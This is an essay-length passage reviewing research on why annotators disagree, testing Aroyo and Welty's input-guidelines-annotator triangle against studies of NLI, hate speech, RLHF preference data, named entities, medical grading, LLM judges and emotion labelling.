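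The analysis of ambiguity is partly circular, because the researchers flagged an item as ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, but on an item flagged this way, somebody is likely to have chosen a label other than the consensus. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that unclear sentences cause disagreement. In the second analysis, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of an error. The flag affects this result too, because an annotator who stands by an unusual label helps to make the item count as ambiguous and also counts as having made no error. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the flag comes from the annotations and call it descriptive.

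Features measured from the text itself, such as sentence length and shared words, explained almost nothing. This fits Choi's finding that logical words are poor predictors of disagreement. The item variance of 0.55 therefore remains unexplained, so one can't simply attribute it to the input.

With only four annotators, one unusual person could also account for much of the variation. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, offer better evidence that VariErr's annotators had lasting habits. They trained a program to identify which annotator had written a label and its explanation, after removing as much of the item's content as they could. It was right 57 per cent of the time from one example and 96 per cent from the average of 50 examples, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. But writing style alone, such as length and the use of words like "might",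 gave 50 per cent accuracy, so the annotators may be easy to recognise by how they write without differing much in how they reason.

Missing answers can distort such comparisons. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Counting only those items raised this person's agreement with the others about fivefold, though the others also agreed more with each other on those items. In VariErr, annotators could answer "I don't know" when none of the three labels seemed suitable, and they did so 331 times. Weber-Genzel and colleagues left these answers out of the second round, but the answers may be the dataset's best evidence about how well the three labels fit the items.

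### An experiment that could isolate the guidelines

Chew and colleagues' model has no term for the guidelines, and their effect could not have been estimated from VariErr, because all four annotators worked from the same instructions. The effects of a gap in those instructions would end up in the other terms. If the guidelines don't say what time a hypothesis refers to, every item that depends on that time will seem difficult. If one annotator always assumes the present and another always assumes the time of the premise, the gap will look like a difference in personal interpretation. Chew and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that two annotators may agree because they learned from the same guidelines and listing instructions among the things their analysis leaves out.

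To measure the effect of the guidelines, researchers could choose 200 NLI items, half of which depend on the time of the hypothesis, and randomly divide 100 people into two groups. One group gets the existing guidelines and the other gets the same guidelines with a rule about time. The effect of the rule is

(A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

where A is the rate of disagreement on the items that the rule covers, and B is the rate on the others. If the rule reduces A from 40 to 15 per cent and B from 30 to 28 per cent, its effect is 25 − 2 = 23 percentage points. The second half of the items is necessary because people with longer guidelines may just read more carefully.

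Two weeks later, everyone would label the items again. Half of the first group would keep the old guidelines and the other half would switch to the new ones. If Abercrombie and colleagues' NLI result holds, about 27 per cent of answers will change even under the same guidelines, so only changes beyond that would count as an effect of the new guidelines. Repeating the items under the same guidelines would also separate personal interpretations, which should last, from momentary noise.

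Some existing studies have parts of this design. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had three annotators rate emojis that language models had produced for the same sentences. Every annotator rated every combination, so the analysis could separate general differences between annotators (29 per cent of the random variation) from differences in how they reacted to particular items (23 per cent). Items accounted for 7 per cent. Removing one of the three annotators could change which model ranked first, so an experiment of this kind needs many annotators. The guidelines did not vary in this study either.

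Röttger and colleagues come closest to what is needed, because they randomly assigned people different instructions for the same posts. But their experiment was about hate speech, each person labelled under only one set of instructions, and the detailed version added many rules at once, so we can't tell from the results which gap caused which disagreement. No comparable experiment seems to exist for NLI.

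Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets with different guidelines, but the items, annotators and definitions of harmful language also differed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise while the researchers refined the guidelines. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.10 to 0.41 over four sets of items. The revisions probably helped, but the annotators also gained practice, and each set contained different items.

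A cheaper option is to have annotators record which guideline they relied on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes. According to the paper, only one earlier project, on antisemitism, required this. But annotators may choose a label for some other reason and cite a rule afterwards.

Even the full experiment might not assign each disagreement to a single corner. A rule about office-holders could settle the item about the Mughal prime minister, but so could a clearer hypothesis that gives the dates. If researchers tested both changes, each might remove most of the disagreement, and the shares for the input and the guidelines would add up to more than 100 per cent. The experiment would still measure how well each remedy works, which is what a project needs to know.

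## Where has the triangle been used beyond NLI?

Researchers who study hate speech, the labelling of names and the grading of medical answers have applied the three corners of Aroyo and Welty's triangle to their own data. Others arrived at a similar division independently. Their work is better evidence that the division is natural, because anyone who starts from the triangle is bound to find three sources of disagreement.

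### Ambiguity and polyphony

Khurana and colleagues give the fullest recent application of the triangle, asking what a model should do about each source of disagreement. They set task ambiguity aside for single items because an unclear definition of hate speech affects a whole dataset. They turn the other two corners into properties that an item can have separately or together. An item is ambiguous if it lacks information that people need to judge it. It is polyphonic if people can validly judge it differently even though its meaning is clear.

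| Item | Example | What is open | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | a call to exclude a group from society | nothing | give the label |
| Ambiguous | a plan to take a "b****" out | whether the word means a dog or insults a person | identify the possible readings |
| Polyphonic | "I hate boomers" | whether boomers can be targets of hate speech | represent the different judgments and recognise what prompts them |
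| Both | "Wow, they are such a great community" | whether the writer is sarcastic and, if so, how serious the insult is | find the right clarifying question and represent the different judgments |

The distinction is useful because the writer could clear up an ambiguous comment by explaining it, but no explanation would settle a polyphonic one. This suggests testing a comment by supplying the missing information and seeing whether people still disagree, as Liu and colleagues did with their rewritten NLI items. Khurana and colleagues suggest estimating a model's uncertainty to find ambiguous items, but consider polyphony hard to measure.

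However, the boomer example could also belong to the guideline corner, since a platform could settle it by adding one line that says whether its rules protect age groups. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about hateful posts. An item may therefore be polyphonic under one set of guidelines and not under another. This is easy to miss if one considers guidelines only at the level of the whole dataset.

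*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using its own three-way division. When annotators disagree about whether a model's output is safe, they may have misunderstood or mishandled the task, which calls for better training and checks. The policy may also be ambiguous, which calls for clearer wording, or the annotators may hold different values, which calls for deliberation about how to accommodate different views. But the paper notes that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. For example, a policy that asks for outputs to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and any clarification would favour somebody's idea of freedom or equality.

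### What current evaluations miss

Khurana and colleagues list seven things a model should do with subjective material. It should recognise when an item is subjective, what type of subjectivity it involves, and why. It should then predict people's judgments accurately, match how common each opinion is, represent minority views, and convey all this without overwhelming the user. They reviewed 64 papers to see which of these abilities researchers had evaluated.

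About nine in ten papers evaluated prediction accuracy, but none tested how well a model conveys different views to users. Khurana and colleagues write that no paper explicitly evaluated whether a model recognises the type of subjectivity, although they list three papers as doing so, including Jiang and de Marneffe's. They found only one paper, Liu and colleagues' work on ambiguous NLI items, that explicitly tested whether a model can identify the reason for subjectivity. They also found that researchers study ambiguity and polyphony separately, and don't check how a mistake about the type or reason affects later predictions.

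This last gap matters because a model can predict a 60 to 40 split correctly and still misclassify its cause. If it treats an ambiguous comment as polyphonic, its output may describe a clash of values when a question about what the writer meant is needed. The scan is only a rough guide to the field because the search was not exhaustive and a single author classified each paper.

### Which of two answers is better?

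Developers of language models often show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of this kind. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs for which nobody had more than a slight preference.

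Zhang and colleagues derived ten categories of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, close to what Jiang and de Marneffe achieved for NLI. Zhang and colleagues did not use the triangle, so the last column gives only the corner or corners that seem closest to each category. The percentages add up to about 160 for each dataset because a pair could belong to several categories.

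| Category | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) | Closest corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | which reading of the prompt to answer | 20 | 22 | input |
| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38 | 44 | annotators or guidelines |
| Format | paragraphs, lists or headings | 20 | 32 | annotators or guidelines |
| Aesthetic taste | the style of creative writing | 14 | 22 | annotators |
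| Complexity | how much the user already knows | 10 | 10 | input or annotators |
| Safety | refusals on safety grounds | 16 | 0 | annotators or guidelines |
| Capabilities | refusals because the model says it can't do the task | 4 | 4 | annotators or guidelines |
| Comply or refuse | whether to answer at all | 5 | 4 | annotators or guidelines |
| Refuse or refuse | which refusal is better | 20 | 0 | annotators or guidelines |
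| Errors | whether an answer contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14 | 24 | annotators |

"Task underspecification" belongs to the input despite its name, because "task" here means what the user asks the model to do. For example, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database) can reasonably be read in two ways. One answer described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

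The categories for style and refusals fit the triangle badly. When asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words about necklaces and another wrote 53. Annotators who differ over these answers may have different tastes, but a rule to prefer the shorter of two adequate answers would make them agree. A policy on dangerous requests would also settle many disputes about refusals. Zhang and colleagues have no category for unclear instructions to annotators, so their figures don't measure how much the guidelines contributed to disagreement.

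The study's error category covers mistakes in the models' answers, such as false statements, which some annotators may overlook or take less seriously than others. The study has no category for careless labelling, so the share of disagreements due to carelessness is unknown. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) nevertheless cites the study as showing that fewer than 25 per cent of the disagreements are due to pure annotation error.

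Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator error. The categories make this plausible but don't prove it, because the researchers inferred the reasons from the prompts and answers. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so verbosity could explain almost any disagreement after the fact. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, pointing out that people often answer such questions without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

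Ordinary reward models' scores don't reflect disagreement among annotators enough. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between the model's scores for two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 0.86 points even when most annotators considered the answers equally good.

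Language models used as judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74 per cent of MultiPref's disputed pairs, almost the same as for pairs on which people agreed (73 per cent). For underspecified prompts, it also scored answers that covered several readings higher (8.5 out of 10 on average) than answers that asked for clarification (6.9). A developer who followed these scores would teach a model to ask fewer clarifying questions, even when a question would serve the user better.

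Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for the effect of annotator background in MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two experts labelled each pair of model responses. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these. Four people from the same group would also sometimes split two against two, so showing that expertise made the difference would require a comparison with such splits within one group. The six models in the data ranked the same under the experts' labels as under the crowd's, though Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86 per cent chance of changing.

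### Names in three languages

In named entity annotation, annotators mark names and label them as people, places, organisations or something else. This task shows how much the share of disagreement from each corner of the triangle depends on how a dataset was made. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites the triangle and uses three categories based on it.

| | English | Danish | Bavarian |
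|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | original and revised labels | two published versions | two independent annotators |
| Disagreements examined | 200 | 118 | 64 |
| Text ambiguity (%) | 9.5 | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Guideline update (%) | 80.0 | 52.5 | 17.2 |
| Annotator error (%) | 10.5 | 41.5 | 67.2 |

The English guidelines account for so much disagreement because the revisers changed them. For example, they labelled national sports teams as organisations instead of places. This is not underspecification, since both sets of rules may have been clear. The Bavarian annotators had no earlier version to differ from, so most of their disagreements were classified as annotator error. In one sentence, somebody is going to Edeka, a supermarket chain, and the annotators disagreed over whether it was a place or an organisation. Peng and colleagues classified this as annotator error in Bavarian, but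 say they would have called it a guideline update in English.

They also limit the annotator corner to mistakes, including those caused by a lack of cultural knowledge, whereas Khurana and colleagues use it for valid differences of opinion. Two people who classified the same 50 English disagreements reached a kappa of 0.62. They found it hardest to tell whether the text lacked context or the annotator lacked knowledge. For instance, "William Hill" can be a businessman or the betting company he founded.

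Work on coreference also found little ambiguity in the text. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026) cites Massimo Poesio and colleagues' 2019 analysis of a game in which players linked expressions that refer to the same thing. Only about 9 per cent of the expressions were genuinely ambiguous. Poesio and colleagues attributed the other disagreements to annotators' errors and to limitations of the labelling scheme and the interface, the last of which has no obvious place in the triangle.

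### Physicians and medical answers

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure all three corners in the same data. HealthBench tests the medical advice of language models, and 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent of the variation in these judgments and differences between physicians for 2.4 per cent, leaving a residual of 81.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas matched the criteria to the guideline corner, the physicians to the annotator corner and the residual to ambiguity in the content.

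These matches don't really work. If most answers meet one criterion and few meet another, judgments vary even when all the physicians agree. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criteria explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of it. The residual includes momentary noise, physicians' reactions to particular cases, and ordinary differences in quality between answers. Its variance is 0.148. Two physicians disagreed about 22 per cent of the time, which for yes-or-no judgments produces a variance of half that rate, or 0.11. So roughly a quarter of the residual probably isn't disagreement.

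A separate comparison is better evidence about the input. Another group of physicians had recorded whether each prompt left something uncertain and, if so, whether more information could resolve it. Disagreement was 28.0 per cent for prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, 13.4 per cent for those with only genuine medical uncertainty, and 13.2 per cent for those with no uncertainty. It seems that physicians can agree on how to judge an answer even when medicine has no firm answer to the question, but agree less easily when they lack information about the patient. This is ambiguity in Khurana and colleagues' sense. But this ambiguity explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and the prompts may have differed in other ways.

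### When the annotators are language models

Language models now do much of the labelling and grading that people used to do. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) list three reasons, very close to those in the triangle, why an item may have no single correct rating: the item is ambiguous, the criteria are ambiguous, or people disagree on principle. In their test on toxic comments, the judge model selected by the usual validation against gold labels performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

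*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models differ most, from people and from each other, on texts that divide human annotators. Citing Aroyo and Welty, it attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the codebook. Models don't have personal backgrounds as people do, so the annotator corner is a less likely explanation, but they may have learned similar habits from human writing. The comparison also can't show whether the ambiguity comes from the text or the codebook.

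The effects of guidelines and annotators can be hard to separate, as in the marking of Thai bar exam essays. In three disputed cases, the rubric (the marking guidelines) did not specify which band an answer belonged in. One examiner gave a low mark every time, two gave a high mark, and three language models gave a middle mark. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) attributes the variation to the rubric, not the raters. But the gap in the rubric only allowed the examiners to differ, and the consistent pattern in their marks suggests that some were habitually stricter than others.

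Clearer rubrics may not make models agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this by having a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five model judges disagreed most. On a dataset of summaries, agreement between the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but the judges agreed no better with human annotators. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria. Aroyo and Welty had made the same complaint about detailed guidelines for human annotators.

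## What does the triangle leave out?

Other researchers have divided the causes of disagreement differently, and most of their schemes include something that doesn't fit neatly into a corner of the triangle. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) lists five causes, based mainly on six datasets of language and images. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) lists three, including the moment at which somebody labels an item. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) uses four for offensive language. Xu and Jurgens keep three sources but widen the guidelines to cover the whole design of the task.

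| Scheme | Input | Guidelines | Annotators | No clear corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma and colleagues | ambiguity, item difficulty | annotation scheme | subjectivity | errors and interface problems |
| Basile and colleagues | characteristics of the item | – | individual differences | the moment of labelling |
| Sandri and colleagues | ambiguity, missing information | – | subjectivity | sloppy annotation |
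| Xu and Jurgens | data factors | task factors | annotator factors | – |

Some of the additions concern what the annotator has to look at, so the input corner can include them if the input is defined more widely. Uma and colleagues separate difficulty from ambiguity because a difficult item has one right answer that people struggle to find. For example, annotators could not tell which animal or vehicle was shown in photographs only 32 pixels wide, but each photograph still had one right label, whereas "John and Anna are married" has two meanings. Sandri and colleagues separate ambiguity from missing information, as in the tweet "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:", which makes little sense without the rest of its thread. Showing annotators the thread would fix this.

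Two of the schemes have no category for guidelines, which is a more serious omission. Basile and colleagues rule out guidelines as a cause by assuming that the task is properly defined. Sandri and colleagues leave them out of a study that assigns causes to real disagreements. In that study, five crowd workers labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and a linguist judged why they had disagreed.

| Cause | Tweets with a 3–2 vote | Tweets with a 4–1 vote | Share of all 2,574 (%) |
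|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66.0 |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 | 19.5 |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14.0 |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |

The linguist had to infer subjectivity from the tweets alone. "2nd wave about to be a bitch" counts as subjective because some people find the swear word offensive and others barely notice it. But a rule about casual swearing would probably settle the label, just as detailed rules removed most of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech. Some of the 66 per cent is therefore due to the guidelines, though nobody can say how much. A second linguist's labels for 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first's (kappa 0.59). Each cause also accounts for nearly the same share of close votes as of lopsided ones, so knowing the cause does little to predict how many people will disagree.

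### The same text under different tasks

Xu and Jurgens state that a text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. Uma and colleagues discuss a dialogue in which a speaker wants to hook an engine up to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". Annotators asked what "it" refers to may choose the engine or the boxcar, but the sentence would be clear if they only had to record where the train was going.

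In the LabelMe dataset, annotators assigned each photograph to one of eight categories, including "street", "inside city" and "tall building". These categories overlap, because a city street can have tall buildings. The majority label was "inside city" for 26 per cent of the photographs with the gold label "street". When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three, the share of majority labels that matched the gold labels rose from 77 to 95 per cent. Some increase is inevitable with fewer categories, but most of the apparent mistakes disappeared.

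ChaosNLI workers split almost evenly between the three labels on the item about Corbett's park, which shows how several corners can contribute to a single vote. Jiang and de Marneffe assign the item to both the input and the guidelines. In their account, annotators who judge "The park used to be named after Corbett" as of today will choose neutral or contradiction, while those who judge it as of 1935, when the park opened, or earlier will choose entailment. But according to the premise, the park got Corbett's name only after India became independent, which was in 1947, so it did not have that name in 1935.

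A different explanation fits the votes better. People who take "used to" to mean only that the park had the name at some time in the past will choose entailment. People who think it also suggests the park no longer has that name will choose neutral if they go strictly by the premise, which doesn't cover what happened later. They will choose contradiction if they assume the name lasted, or know that India still has a Jim Corbett National Park. On this account, the votes depend on the wording, the annotators' own knowledge, and the lack of a rule about suggestions and outside knowledge.

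Removing only one cause of the disagreement would not end it. If the hypothesis were "The park no longer has Corbett's name", nobody would have a reason to choose entailment, but people could still differ between neutral and contradiction. If instead the guidelines ruled out assumptions and outside knowledge, nobody should choose contradiction, but the literal readers would still choose entailment. It would take both changes for everyone to choose neutral.

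The triangle can accommodate this without a fourth corner for interactions, because it doesn't require each disagreement to have a single source. Jiang and de Marneffe allow an item several categories, and CrowdTruth's developers expected ambiguity in one corner to affect the others. The objection applies to studies that assign each item one cause and report the shares. Sandri and colleagues gave about 40 per cent of their tweets more than one category, most often subjectivity with missing information, but their published totals count only the most likely category for each tweet.

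### The same label for different reasons

Label counts also hide differences between people who agree. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) recruited 48 people to relabel 122 MNLI items and explain every label they chose, with at least ten people per item. In the resulting dataset, LiveNLI, people chose the same label for very different reasons on 16 of the 122 items, or about 13 per cent.

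Two people can differ in ways that the triangle describes and still give the same label. In one example, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two people chose contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. Jiang and de Marneffe's earlier taxonomy classifies the assumption that both sentences concern the same season as coreference, which belongs to the guidelines, and the guess about what the speaker loves as probabilistic enrichment, which belongs to the input.

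*LiTEx* (2025) reports much more variation of this kind. It sorts explanations into eight types, such as those that rely on word meaning, on something the premise doesn't mention, or on world knowledge. Of 1,002 SNLI items with three explanations each, 61 per cent had explanations of more than one type for the same label (78 per cent for entailment and 48 per cent for neutral). But the writers were given the label first and had to justify it, so the result may well overstate how many ways people actually reach a label.

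Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, avoided this problem by applying the eight types to LiveNLI and VariErr, where people explained their own choices. They compared four annotators from each dataset. When all four chose the same label, 24 per cent of explanation pairs in VariErr differed in type, and 38 per cent in LiveNLI. In LiveNLI, the figure was 40 per cent when the annotators split two against two, so unanimous annotators reasoned only slightly more alike than divided ones.

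People can also give different labels for the same reason. One premise in both datasets describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing agencies and what evidence would support or contradict those hunches. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One LiveNLI annotator chose neutral because nothing in the text shows whether they were realistic. Another chose contradiction and wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." The two seem to have understood the text in the same way. LiveNLI used the word "false" for contradiction, and the second annotator may have taken it to mean "unsupported". If so, the problem is with the label set, even though the votes look like a disagreement about the hunches.

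Hong and colleagues also found that annotators who reason in the same way tend to choose the same label, while those who choose the same label are less likely to reason in the same way. This is partly because of how the categories are defined. Saying that the premise doesn't mention something is almost the definition of neutral, so two people who give that explanation will usually choose the same label.

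In the triangle's defence, it is meant to explain disagreement, and Jiang and de Marneffe deliberately left out cases where annotators reach the same label for different reasons. That is a fair reply as long as nobody treats agreement as proof that an item is clear. Ogden and Richards's original triangle, which has a thought at the top instead of a worker, would have handled these cases better, because two people with different thoughts would differ even if they used the same word. Datasets usually keep only the worker's label. Fixing this doesn't require adding a new cause to the triangle, but projects do have to collect reasons as well as labels.

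Annotators' reasons also cast doubt on where researchers have placed some causes of disagreement. In another LiveNLI item, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of his stance. Some annotators considered whether his following was very large, while others accepted that it was and considered whether his stance was the reason. Jiang and colleagues call this a difference in the "question under discussion" and found it in 28 of the 122 items. In their revised taxonomy, it replaces both categories that Jiang and de Marneffe had assigned to annotator behaviour. A reader who overlooks "said the report", for example, may simply think the sentence is about hospital beds.

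Jiang and de Marneffe had used the same idea in 2022 to explain the item about magnet schools, but they placed it under coreference and therefore under the guidelines. So within a year, closely related studies had put the same phenomenon in two different corners. When one of the researchers recoded the LiveNLI items from people's explanations, the new categories agreed poorly with those the linguists had assigned from the text (alpha of 0.30). The linguists had agreed with each other much more. Some of the gap may come from the revised categories or from having only one recoder. Even so, two experts who agree on why an item divides people may not have found the reasons those people would give.

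### Where do errors belong?

Aroyo and Welty attributed bad work to the annotator, which is right when someone clicks without reading. But annotators may also misread a sentence because it is convoluted, or misapply a rule because its wording is confusing. Jiang and de Marneffe's taxonomy has no category for errors.

Estimates of how often errors cause disagreement vary widely. Uma and colleagues cite projects that attributed 15 and 25 per cent of their disagreements to annotator error, and another that put the figure at 30 per cent for difficult items. Sandri and colleagues found only 12 such cases among 2,574 tweets. In LiveNLI, 6 of the 1,415 explanations showed that the annotator had misread a sentence, although all six came with a label that differed from everyone else's.

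Careful recruitment and the method of detection probably both explain some of the low figures. Sandri and colleagues' linguist could recognise an error only if no sensible person would choose the label, as when a worker marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive. If the same worker had labelled a tweet about Donald Trump without reading it, the linguist would have attributed the disagreement to subjectivity. Their 0.5 per cent is therefore a minimum. In VariErr's procedure, annotators reconsider their own reasons, which can reveal errors that look like opinions.

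Uma and colleagues put errors and interface problems in a category of their own. This makes errors visible but mixes up where a disagreement started, which the corners of the triangle represent, with whether the resulting label is defensible. For instance, two people may disagree about an ambiguous pronoun because both readings are possible, or because one of them overlooked a name earlier in the sentence. The input is involved in both cases, but only the second contains an error. Recording whether each label is defensible, alongside the source of the disagreement, would make more sense than adding a fourth corner.

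Xu and Jurgens' distinction between systematic and random variation is useful for similar reasons. They introduce it because a model can learn a systematic difference but not a random one. Systematic choices can still be errors, since an annotator who chooses entailment whenever two sentences share many words will often be wrong. Random variation can also occur between two defensible labels, as when someone reads "John and Anna are married" one way today and the other way next week.

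### Interfaces, pay and tired annotators

Phrase Detectives, the online game in which players link expressions that refer to the same thing, shows how an interface can create disagreement. In one of its texts, a little girl is loved by everyone, "but most of all by her grandmother". A program had marked "most of all by her grandmother" as an expression to label, although it doesn't refer to anything. Players could not correct the boundaries. Most of them said the words introduced something new, while others called them a description. Uma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in a sample of the game's documents to the interface. For OntoNotes, a standard dataset for the same kind of task, they cite a study that attributed 43 per cent of disagreements to limitations of the interface and the annotation scheme, 31 per cent to ambiguity and 25 per cent to error.

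Xu and Jurgens add several other conditions to the list. Annotators vary more on fine-grained scales than on yes-or-no questions because a longer scale offers more ways to differ. They may get tired, settle for an answer that is good enough, or choose labels strategically to earn more. The order of the items can also affect their judgments. Better interfaces don't always increase agreement, since some help people point out an ambiguity that a simple choice of labels would hide.

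Many of these conditions fit the triangle if its guideline corner covers the whole design of the task, as Xu and Jurgens propose. Project organizers choose the interface, scale, label set and rate of pay as well as the instructions, and can change any of them without changing the items or the annotators. This also settles whether the corner contains the labels or the guidelines, because it contains both. But "task design" is a very broad diagnosis, and someone still has to find out whether to rewrite a rule, merge two labels or repair the interface.

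The change would also draw attention to task design, which has been neglected. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and found that methods for learning from disagreement concentrate on the annotators and seldom represent the design of the task explicitly. They also note that researchers often treat disagreement as a property of a dataset, when it partly results from how a project collected the labels.

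Tiredness and order are harder to fit into the triangle. Basile and colleagues note that a person may answer the same question differently at different times because their state of mind changes or their attention lapses. The label then changes even though the item, guidelines and annotator stay the same. Abercrombie and colleagues' repeated labels show that this happens often, at least on contested items.

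Counting tiredness as a fact about the annotator would put lasting and passing differences in the same corner, though they need different remedies. Researchers who want a wider range of views have to recruit other people, whereas those with tired annotators can shorten the sessions. The effect of order doesn't really belong to the annotator either, because it depends on which item came before. The occasion is therefore the strongest candidate for a new category. It is also fairly easy to study, since researchers can repeat items and randomise their order without guessing at annotators' reasons.

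### Classifying patterns instead of causes

A 2026 paper on emotions, *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, takes a different approach and classifies the patterns that disagreement forms, which it calls "signatures", without claiming to know their causes. Three people labelled passages from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions. The paper shows how different sets of answers can produce the same totals:

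| Pattern | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two emotions at once | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion |
| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation |
| A missing answer | fear and anticipation | fear | left blank |

In each row, two of the three annotators chose fear and one chose anticipation, assuming a blank counts as a "no". The totals don't show whether anyone thought the two emotions belonged together.

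Individual records can answer that question for the book as a whole. The paper uses a measure called lift:

lift = P(annotator 3 chooses anticipation | annotator 1 chooses fear) / P(annotator 3 chooses anticipation)

When annotator 1 chose fear, annotator 3 was about one and a half times as likely as usual to choose anticipation (a lift of 1.52, where 1 means that the two choices are unrelated). Yet each of them combined the two labels less often than chance would predict, with lifts of 0.88 and 0.80. Fear and anticipation therefore seem to be alternative readings of the same passages. Anger and disgust, by contrast, had high lifts both between the annotators (2.41 when annotator 1 chose anger) and within annotator 1's own answers (2.31), which suggests that the two emotions often occur together. The evidence for fear and anticipation is weaker, because annotator 3 was slightly less likely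 than usual to choose fear when annotator 1 chose anticipation.

Two larger datasets show other patterns. In one, annotators rated the strength of each emotion, so disagreement about whether an emotion was present can be separated from disagreement about how strong it was. Annotators disagreed about whether fear was present roughly twice as much as they did for anger, but disagreement about strength varied little between emotions. In the other dataset, some annotators generally chose more labels than others. Even with this difference accounted for, annotators varied in which similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, they tended to combine.

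This approach complements the triangle but can't replace it. Its advantage is that patterns are visible in the data, whereas causes usually have to be guessed. But the same pattern can have several causes. According to the paper, an overlap between two emotions may come from the text, the list of labels or both. The approach also requires each annotator's individual answers, which many published datasets don't include.

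Sometimes an annotator's comment provides the missing evidence. For one passage, annotator 1 chose anticipation and fear, while annotator 3 left the main label blank and typed "pessimism" into a free-text field. Pessimism is close to a mixture of anticipation and fear, so they probably read the passage in much the same way, but the list of eight emotions had no single word for pessimism. Without the comment, the labels would suggest that one annotator saw emotions that the other didn't.
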